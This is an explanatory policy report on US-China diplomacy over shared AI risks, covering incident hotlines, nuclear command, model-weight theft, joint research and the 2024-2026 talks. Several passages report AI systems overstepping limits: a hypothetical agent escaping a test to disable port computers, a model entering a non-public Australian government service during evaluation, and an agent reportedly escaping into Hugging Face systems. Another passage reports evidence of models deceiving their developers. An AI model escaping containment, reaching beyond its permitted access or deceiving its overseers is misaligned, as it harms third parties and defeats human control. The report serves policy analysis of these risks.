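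Even a brief loss of control could start a crisis if the victim took it for an attack. Suppose an AI agent broke out of a test at a Chinese company and disabled the computers of an American port. American investigators would see an intrusion from China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may find it harder to tell malfunction from deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Her essay opens a Chinese collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

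Both governments would benefit from a quick warning in such a case, since neither wants a software fault to lead to retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. The warning would be more convincing if it came with help an attacker would not want to give, such as instructions for shutting the agent down.

### Nuclear decisions

Neither the United States nor China wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so an officer who decides to launch may still rely on an AI system that sorts radar signals and ranks the options. Bucknall and colleagues therefore describe the statement too broadly when they add that the two countries agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

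Sun thinks that AI could have benefits in these systems and that a complete ban on it is unrealistic. He proposes that the two sides break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps and look for the dangers in each. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, explains that guarding the launch button is not enough because AI is spread through many points in a large system of people and machines.

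Qi also describes a danger on which the two sides' interests differ. AI can help the stronger side find the other's hidden missiles, which might tempt it to strike first. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. China has far fewer warheads, so it has more to fear from this than the United States, and American commanders are unlikely to give up better reconnaissance to reassure Beijing. Qi's remedies include a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has promised this since 1964, but the United States has always declined to.

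### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about theft of weights in both China and the United States. Chinese laboratories mentioned the possibility in a 2021 industry report, and a Chinese standards body has told companies to separate the computers that train models from those that run them. American developers promised the White House that they would protect their weights.

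The United States and China share an interest in stopping third parties from stealing AI models, since a criminal who stole an American model could use it against China. But each side mainly wants to protect its own models, and a country that is behind may gain more from theft than from preventing it. The United States also has more to lose, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so thieves have little to steal from them.

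### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' stated concerns. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, official standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. Researchers who read both languages marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of rule each discussed. Two of the researchers separately judged whether the countries' views on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

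| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
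| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; liability; trial schemes |

The strong overlaps concern ordinary product quality. There is less overlap on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build chemical or biological weapons. In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden asked how much more a model would help someone build such a weapon than the internet already does. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model can pass that test by refusing to answer, while the American question requires testers to find out what the model knows. Chinese standard-setters mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later one.

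These results are dated, and the American and Chinese samples differ in who wrote them. American executive agencies wrote 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. The study therefore compares a former American government partly with Chinese firms. The researchers acknowledge their reliance on the rescinded order and did not calculate how consistently different people would sort the same passages. An earlier comparison, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), also quotes joint declarations, which make agreement look closer than it is because they contain only what both sides accepted.

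Specialists have worked on the language problem for years. Since October 2019, Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security, and each has published three reports on terminology. Even so, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the 2026 government talks to begin with basics such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

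### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed

Scientists have gone further than their governments. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 near Oxford. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signatories from the first four meetings, who include the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic.

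In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five "red lines", set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
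- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

To enforce the red lines, the scientists proposed that governments register large training runs and that countries whose rules failed an international audit lose access to world markets. They also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for emergency agreements between states and for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed evidence that AI systems were already deceiving their developers.

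The agreement is substantive, but the participants chose to attend because they already took the danger seriously. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the red lines, but this did not commit them to anything. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers even an official agreement on red lines too much to hope for in the next phase of talks.

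Meanwhile, AI has moved closer to those lines. At the London meeting in April 2026, the signatories warned that some frontier models could carry out cyberattacks that had once taken specialists weeks of work. They expected non-state actors with very limited means to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

Their London proposals are more practical. Governments would test models for hacking and biological skills, delay the release of those that crossed a legal threshold, and give defenders early access so that they could fix software first. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check each order for dangerous sequences. Each country could do nearly all of this on its own, though a few measures, such as exchanging information about attacks, need direct contact between the rivals.

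### How joint research can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks a state takes when it does technical safety research with a rival. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because a technique that makes models more dependable can also make them more useful for harm. It may advance the rival's capabilities more than the state's own, which mainly worries the country in the lead. It may expose secrets, because studying how AI might attack a power grid reveals where the grid is weak. Finally, it may give the rival opportunities for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

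They then rate four areas of research against these dangers.

| Research area | Advances dangerous capabilities overall | Advances the rival's capabilities | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
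| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research, meaning work on ways to confirm a claim, is a relatively safe area for rivals to work on together because they can restrict the checks to facts they already know. But engineers who design a checking device may need to know how the rival's chips work, and one side could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

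Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents or a list of steps for securing weights. They are best suited to cooperation between rivals because they record existing knowledge and give nobody access to a model. The usual problem is that states and companies push for standards that favour their own products.

Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it serves many purposes. A shared computing centre built for safety experiments could also train a harmful model, though partners would be more likely to notice misuse there than at a private site. Sharing evaluations, or tests of what models can do, can also help a rival get more out of its own models, though this risk is less obvious. To find a model's upper limit, testers look for instructions that bring out its best performance, and a rival who learns those instructions can use them too. For example, simply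 telling earlier models to "think step by step" improved their answers on many tasks.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often joint projects leaked secrets, and "minimal" does not stand for any particular probability. All 22 researchers listed Western affiliations, so a Chinese group might rate the same projects differently, for instance by worrying more about American sabotage. The researchers also set out to assess risks, not to compare benefits, and a protocol may be safe largely because it changes little.

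The four dangers are more useful for assessing a specific project than for ranking whole fields. Bucknall and colleagues note that general testing software, a form of infrastructure, would probably reveal nothing sensitive, while some verification work would bring inspectors into data centres.

### Two projects compared

Suppose the United States and China adopt a shared form for reporting AI incidents. It records when the incident began, what kind of system was involved, what harm it did, whether it is still running and whom to call.

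Agreeing on the reporting form would not make anyone's models more capable or teach either side anything new about building them. Only a completed form might reveal secrets, such as a flaw in military software or the abilities of an unreleased model. The governments could reduce this risk by asking for an incident's effects and leaving out methods. Sabotage would mostly consist of lies, such as reporting a deliberate attack as an accident or sending false alarms to waste the other government's time. These lies would not give a government access to the other's systems, and the risk is manageable as long as officials treat a report as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

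Suppose scientists from both countries jointly test their best models to see whether one could help a novice make a biological weapon. They would need difficult questions, correct answers, prompts that draw out everything a model knows, and access to versions without the usual safeguards.

The tests could advance dangerous capabilities by giving developers with bad intentions a score to improve. The country with weaker models would learn the leader's methods for getting better answers from models. The danger to secrets is even greater, because specialists who write the answers may have to draw on classified research, and their choice of questions would show which attacks their government fears. A visitor with access to an unguarded model might also copy it, or sabotage the tests by writing faulty questions that let a dangerous model pass.

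The two sides could still coordinate biological testing without doing it together. They could agree on which abilities to look for and what result should delay a release, then each test their own models with their own secret questions. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on such tests and thresholds, and these would expose much less than a joint laboratory. But each side would then have to trust the other's results. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua wants scientists to work out independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues mention early systems that keep test questions private, but a secure test for weapons knowledge between rivals would be far more demanding.

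### Starting with farms, schools and clinics

Turobov, Coyle and Harding's *Moving beyond competition*, a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, proposes that rivals start by cooperating on AI in agriculture, education, health care, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. Governments could agree on practical projects without first settling broad principles, then extend what worked to harder subjects. Sun likewise suggests pilot projects in climate monitoring, farming, education and disease forecasting, though he expects only a modest improvement in relations.

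The Bennett School's evidence does not show that rivals would agree. Turobov and colleagues analysed 714 documents from the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that the four bodies' approaches to AI complement one another. But 508 of the documents come from NATO and the OECD, and neither China nor Russia belongs to either body. Projects on two supposedly easy subjects, health and education, would also need patients' or pupils' records, and privacy is the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap.

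Turobov and colleagues also do not test whether successful cooperation in easier areas carries over to security. There are historical reasons to doubt that it does. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign against smallpox, which an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led for its first decade. The campaign eradicated the disease, but during it the Soviet military secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The United States and China have had a science agreement since 1979, and agriculture was among its earliest subjects. When they renewed it in December 2024, they kept cooperation going by limiting it to basic research and leaving out critical and emerging technologies.

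Contacts between scientists have helped security when they worked on the security problem itself. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site, two years before the governments' Joint Verification Experiment. By the same reasoning, disease monitoring is the most promising of the civilian projects. A system that spots unusual outbreaks early would help against an AI-designed germ whether or not it made the two governments trust each other. A joint project on crop yields would help farmers, but there is little reason to expect it to ease agreement on cyberattacks.

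### Acting alone

A developer can also reduce a shared danger without any agreement, for example by removing hazardous material from its training data. The London signatories want developers who publish their models' weights to filter out the most dangerous biological knowledge. They consider this one of the few safeguards available for open-weight models, though they think it would only slow the spread of that knowledge.

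Others can train a published model further and may be able to restore what its developer took out. The signatories also ask governments to help keep the most worrying pathogen data away from anyone who would use it for such training.

The United States has held back AI models without a deal with its rivals, but it did so for its own security. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two of its models after a hacking incident linked to China.

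Unilateral restraint avoids most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe because rivals exchange no staff, secrets or access, but it lasts only as long as the company or government that chose it wants. Outsiders can at least check the result when the model's weights are public. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test its hacking ability, but a Chinese laboratory can test a closed American model only through whatever access its owner allows.

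## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what has come of it?

The United States and China have held official talks on some of these shared dangers since May 2024, with a long break. By December 2026 the talks had produced three results, none of which limits what either country may build: one joint position on nuclear weapons, an AI dialogue that each government calls by a different name, and an agreement to set up a warning channel, whose rules neither has published.

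### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, a diplomat who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

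Each side explained how it handles AI risk. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement, and no second round of talks followed before Biden left office.

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, attribute the stall in Geneva partly to who attended. They want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts. This is sensible, since the talks need people who can explain how laboratories test models as well as people who can commit their governments, but better delegations would still have brought the same two grievances to Geneva.

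When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also said that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly.

The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, not the systems that inform or carry out that decision, and it does not define "human control". Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, describes the agreement in similarly narrow terms. So does Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, which describes an agreement that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war.

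The Lima statement required nothing new of the United States, whose policy was already broader. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a bigger step for China, which an American official had publicly urged in May 2024 to make this kind of commitment.

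Brookings credits the groundwork for Lima to five years of unofficial talks that it ran with Tsinghua University. It has an interest in that claim, but the timing is consistent with it, since the talks began in 2019 and the only official AI session before Lima had produced nothing.

### From the break to New York

Official talks on AI lapsed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Xi and Trump met in South Korea that October, and the Chinese account listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation, but no AI talks followed.

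Unofficial contacts continued. In the same month, American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" and that a complete economic separation would be "unbearable", according to a text from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). The participants could not bind their governments, but their text shows that some people on both sides still saw AI risks as shared after the break.

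Trump and Xi restarted the official process in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in answer to a question at a press briefing that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. His statement, published on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, gave no date or agenda. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed the plan only informally.

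Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks would take place in September and that Bessent would lead the American side. Quartz noted that the two governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda. By early September they were planning to hold the talks in the middle of the month. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them as the first talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

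Bessent was also among the most vocal advocates of winning the AI race. On 8 September he said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He could believe this and still want a warning when a Chinese system goes wrong, but he seems unlikely to offer a limit that might put the US lead at risk.

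The AI talks took place in New York as part of a wider negotiation. China's Ministry of Commerce called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of consultations, the eighth, also covered tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock diplomatic phrase that doesn't indicate what either side offered.

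This arrangement gives AI a place in meetings that senior officials already attend, and it also ties AI to the trade dispute. Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade, spoke to Bessent by video on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues expressed "serious concern" about new American economic restrictions. It does not mention AI, although the next AI exchange was due that month.

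### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on the last day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on 26 September. The table compares their passages on AI. The American wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

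| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
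| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese passages on AI are nearly identical in substance, so officials probably agreed on the wording before each government released its own version. Each passage is only three sentences long. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list.

The clearest disagreement is over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) also reported that the two presidents had agreed on the new name. But the Chinese text kept "AI", as did Beijing's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen two months later.

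This may not matter in ordinary talks, because the Trump administration uses its term for all AI, but it could matter in an emergency. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but an incident involving less capable AI could also cause a crisis. An official who took "SI incident" in the researchers' sense might decide that a fault in an ordinary AI agent did not qualify. Agreeing on one definition in both languages would remove the problem, whatever the two governments call the technology.

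The two governments have also described the purpose of the dialogue differently. In May, Guo said the two countries should promote AI development as well as improve AI governance. After the September summit, Beijing called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). American officials have talked mostly about risk. China may therefore expect something from the dialogue that the United States has no plans to give, such as easier access to technology.

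### The military track

The Chinese text covers the armed forces in a separate paragraph after the eight items. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but set no date. Xi had also called for a regular military dialogue to prevent crises, according to Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026).

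The paragraph does not mention AI, and the AI item does not mention the armed forces. If a faulty AI agent got into a naval supply network, two sets of officials might each wait for the other to call, or both might call and give different accounts.

A working hotline does little good if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A memorandum could require each side to answer within a set time, but a minister could still refuse during a dispute.

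### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

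If the United States and China exchanged testing practices, their official talks would have technical content for the first time. They could safely compare how a laboratory decides when to test a model, or who has the authority to delay its release. But sharing test questions or prompts would carry the dangers of joint testing.

Bessent set low expectations, saying that "our interests will not always coincide" and making no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). He described the wider aim of American policy as "to de-risk, not to decouple" (Treasury text, quoted in Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). China has not published a matching agenda. Its September text did not mention model testing or human judgment (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds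 Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the meetings there. Xi told him that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump can oppose global rules and still exchange warnings with China, so these positions allow for a bilateral dialogue, but they leave little room for the two countries to sponsor a global agreement together.

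Xinhua's account has one sentence on AI, after drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud. The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but the account does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Bessent said in November that the presidents had agreed on a joint rule that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the account does not mention that either. Xi urged human control in terms broad enough to include such a rule, but the account does not record both presidents accepting it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

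It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and no result was public in early December. The session may have been held without an announcement, or it may have been postponed. The two sides may also count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the session, because Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. An unannounced session could still be useful, as the navies' private yearly meetings were during the Cold War. If the session was postponed, the governments missed the first date they had set for the dialogue, at a time when relations were unusually warm.

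The table shows where each step falls on the scale of commitment, which runs from shared statements to communication channels, joint technical work and, finally, verified limits.

| Date | Step | Depth | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Exchange of views, without even a shared statement | No second round |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Shared statement | No means of checking it |
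| May 2026 | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Promise to talk | The New York talks in September |
| September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue | Promise to talk, which could grow into technical exchange | November session unconfirmed |
| September 2026 | AI incident channel | Communication channel, not yet shown to be working | Rules unpublished |
| September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication | Communication channel, promised | No date set for signing |
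| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | Shared statement at most | No published joint text |

### How would the incident channel work?

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. The idea predates the September summit. Lawfare published a proposal for an AI incidents hotline in 2024, arguing that the two countries should not wait for "the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis". The September texts commit the governments to a channel but give no details. Bessent added a few in November, and the rest remain open.

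| Step | What the public texts and Bessent have settled | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Something goes wrong | The incident must be serious and involve the sender's own models | How serious; whether near misses and military systems count |
| A government sends a warning | It should do so swiftly | Which office sends it; how that office finds out |
| The other government receives it | Nothing | Which office answers; whether it has staff at night |
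| The two sides respond | Nothing | Whether they must reply, share evidence, help or hold back |
| A government stays silent | Nothing | Whether silence has any consequence |

Two cases from 2026 show how hard the first step is. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence the model had reached individual patients' records. In the other case, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for security studies, cites this escape as a reason for the United States and China to keep talking.

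Neither case is known to have harmed China. If the channel is only for incidents that damage the other country, Washington would have had no reason to report them. If it is for any serious failure of control, both might qualify, and reporting them would show Beijing a lot about weaknesses in American testing. A low threshold could also produce too many minor reports, while a high one could leave the channel unused for years, and nobody would have practice using it.

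A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a way to draw the line. Each promised to warn the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Because the test was the danger of a mistaken war, neither side had to measure the damage first. The owner of the weapon also had to try at once to make it harmless, and both sides were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

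A similar rule for AI could cover any unauthorised or unexplained action by an AI system that the other country might interpret as an attack. An AI agent loose in a Chinese power company's network would qualify, but the Australian case would not. The two governments would need a second rule for dangers that spread without looking like an attack, such as a stolen model that can help people make biological weapons.

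Governments may also be slow to learn of a failure. Private companies build most of the leading models in both countries, so a company's engineers will usually notice a problem before any official does. They may not recognise it as a failure at first, and the company's lawyers may want to investigate before telling anyone. A promise between governments to warn each other swiftly therefore depends on the rules that make companies report failures to those governments.

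Neither government has named an office to handle messages sent through the channel. Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States, but the Treasury does not run the US response to cyberattacks, and China's trade negotiators do not run China's. Each government should probably choose an office that already deals with network emergencies around the clock and can quickly reach a president or a defence minister.

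Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks the gap after the warning is just as dangerous. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Including instructions for stopping an escaped agent would make a warning more believable, but Washington might withhold them because they would reveal how the agent works.

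### Why a government might stay silent

A government that reports an accident gives away secrets, admits a failure, and may give its critics at home an argument for stricter rules. A rough calculation shows when a government will see silence as the better choice.

Suppose that a mistaken retaliation would cost the government responsible for the accident 20 points, and that admitting the accident would cost it 1 point in embarrassment and lost secrets. If the rival traces the accident without having had a warning, it takes it for an attack 30 per cent of the time. A warning cuts that to 10 per cent, but it also makes certain that the rival knows about the accident. Let q be the chance that the rival would trace the accident anyway. Then:

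cost of silence = 20 × 0.3 × q = 6q

cost of a warning = 20 × 0.1 + 1 = 3

Sending a warning is better for the government than staying silent only if q is above 0.5, so it will tend to report accidents that the rival would probably discover and hide the rest.

The result depends heavily on whether the rival believes warnings. If a warning lowers the chance of a misreading only from 30 to 25 per cent, the expected loss from sending one is 20 × 0.25 + 1 = 6 points. The expected loss from silence is never higher than that, even if the rival is sure to trace the accident, so the government gains nothing by sending a warning. A channel that nobody trusts would therefore go unused, however good the equipment.

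The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out harm that comes back to the sender. A government has a stronger reason to warn its rival if an escaped agent is still spreading and only the rival can stop it on the rival's networks. The calculation also treats each accident separately, whereas a government caught hiding one would be less likely to be believed later. Even so, the two sides could encourage honest warnings by making them less risky to send. They could agree that a report is not an admission of legal fault, and that the first message need not explain how the model works. Regular practice with small incidents would also help, because each side would learn what a truthful report from the other looks like.

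### How specialists read the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want a small dialogue in which the two sides exchange technical practices without negotiating anything. It would concentrate on cyberattacks, help with weapons and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. In EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, likewise predicted a modest start, with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could limit even that.

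Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposes a bolder bargain in which the United States would loosen export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. This would offer China something in return, which it may want before it accepts real limits. The narrower approach is easier to start and fits what the two governments have done so far, but it is not obvious how it would lead to a limit on either side.

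According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and some commentators said that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American controls whatever the talks produced, and Washington did announce further chip restrictions in November. Their account of American motives suits Beijing, and it does not explain why American officials had raised similar dangers in Geneva two years earlier.

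The Tsinghua CISS commentary argues that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to propose many of the topics. Competition could then overshadow the shared risks unless both governments act more in line with their stated aims. The September and November texts support this criticism, since nearly every specific proposal in public has come from Bessent. Beijing may prefer to negotiate in private, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from a lack of interest.

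Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting since May. They could use it to name the office at each end of the incident channel without giving up any advantage in the AI race. If they still have not done so by the end of that meeting, the sceptics will have their strongest case so far.

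## What have wider groups of states agreed on civilian and military AI?

The United States and China have accepted several of the same AI texts as members of larger groups of states, but none of them limits what either country may build. In the table, "accepted" means that a state let a text pass without a vote, which takes less commitment than signing it.

| Text | Field | United States | China | Russia | Number of states |
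|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Military | Signed | Signed | Not invited | About 60 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Civilian | Signed | Signed | Absent | 28 and the EU |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Military | Sponsored, later suspended its work | Did not sign | Did not sign | 58 by late 2024 |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Civilian | Sponsored | Co-sponsored | Accepted | All UN members, without a vote |
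| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Civilian | Co-sponsored | Sponsored | Accepted | All UN members, without a vote |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Military | Signed | Did not sign | Not invited | 61 |
| First UN resolution on military AI, December 2024 | Military | For | For | Against | 159 for |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Civilian | Refused | Signed | Did not sign | About 60 |
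| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Civilian | Accepted, then voted against the panel's members | Accepted | Accepted | All UN members, without a vote |
| Second UN resolution on military AI, October 2025 | Military | Against | For | Against | Over 150 for |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Military | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not invited | 35 of 85 present |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Civilian | Signed | Signed | Signed | More than 80 |
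| Mandate on autonomous weapons, Geneva, November 2026 | Military | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | 128, by consensus |

### Civilian AI

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China over the objections of some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that each country would choose its own rules. China took part in the next summit, hosted by South Korea in May 2024, but did not sign the ministerial statement.

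The two UN resolutions of 2024 were the high point of agreement between the United States and China. The American one encouraged governments to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and to share its benefits with poorer countries. The Chinese one was about training and technical help for developing countries. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Chinese diplomats could use to argue against American export controls. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, but neither resolution is binding and both leave out military AI, so co-sponsoring committed neither country to much.

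The Trump administration was less willing to sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 states, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The US government disliked the statement's support for international governance. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

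In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States did not block the decision, but in September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states, including China and Russia, voted for them, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

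The panel warned in June 2026 that AI "could cause catastrophic harm", according to UN News' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to align how they test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, because a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one". He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require companies to test any system children can use. The meeting could not require any of this. The Dialogue's mandate covers only civilian AI, though Guterres also discussed killer robots in his speech. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

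The United States did sign the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, at a summit India organised around access to AI and economic growth. The declaration lists voluntary initiatives and contains no firm commitments. At the same summit, Kratsios repeated his government's rejection of global governance, and he evidently saw no conflict between that position and signing the declaration.

### Two groups, with different members

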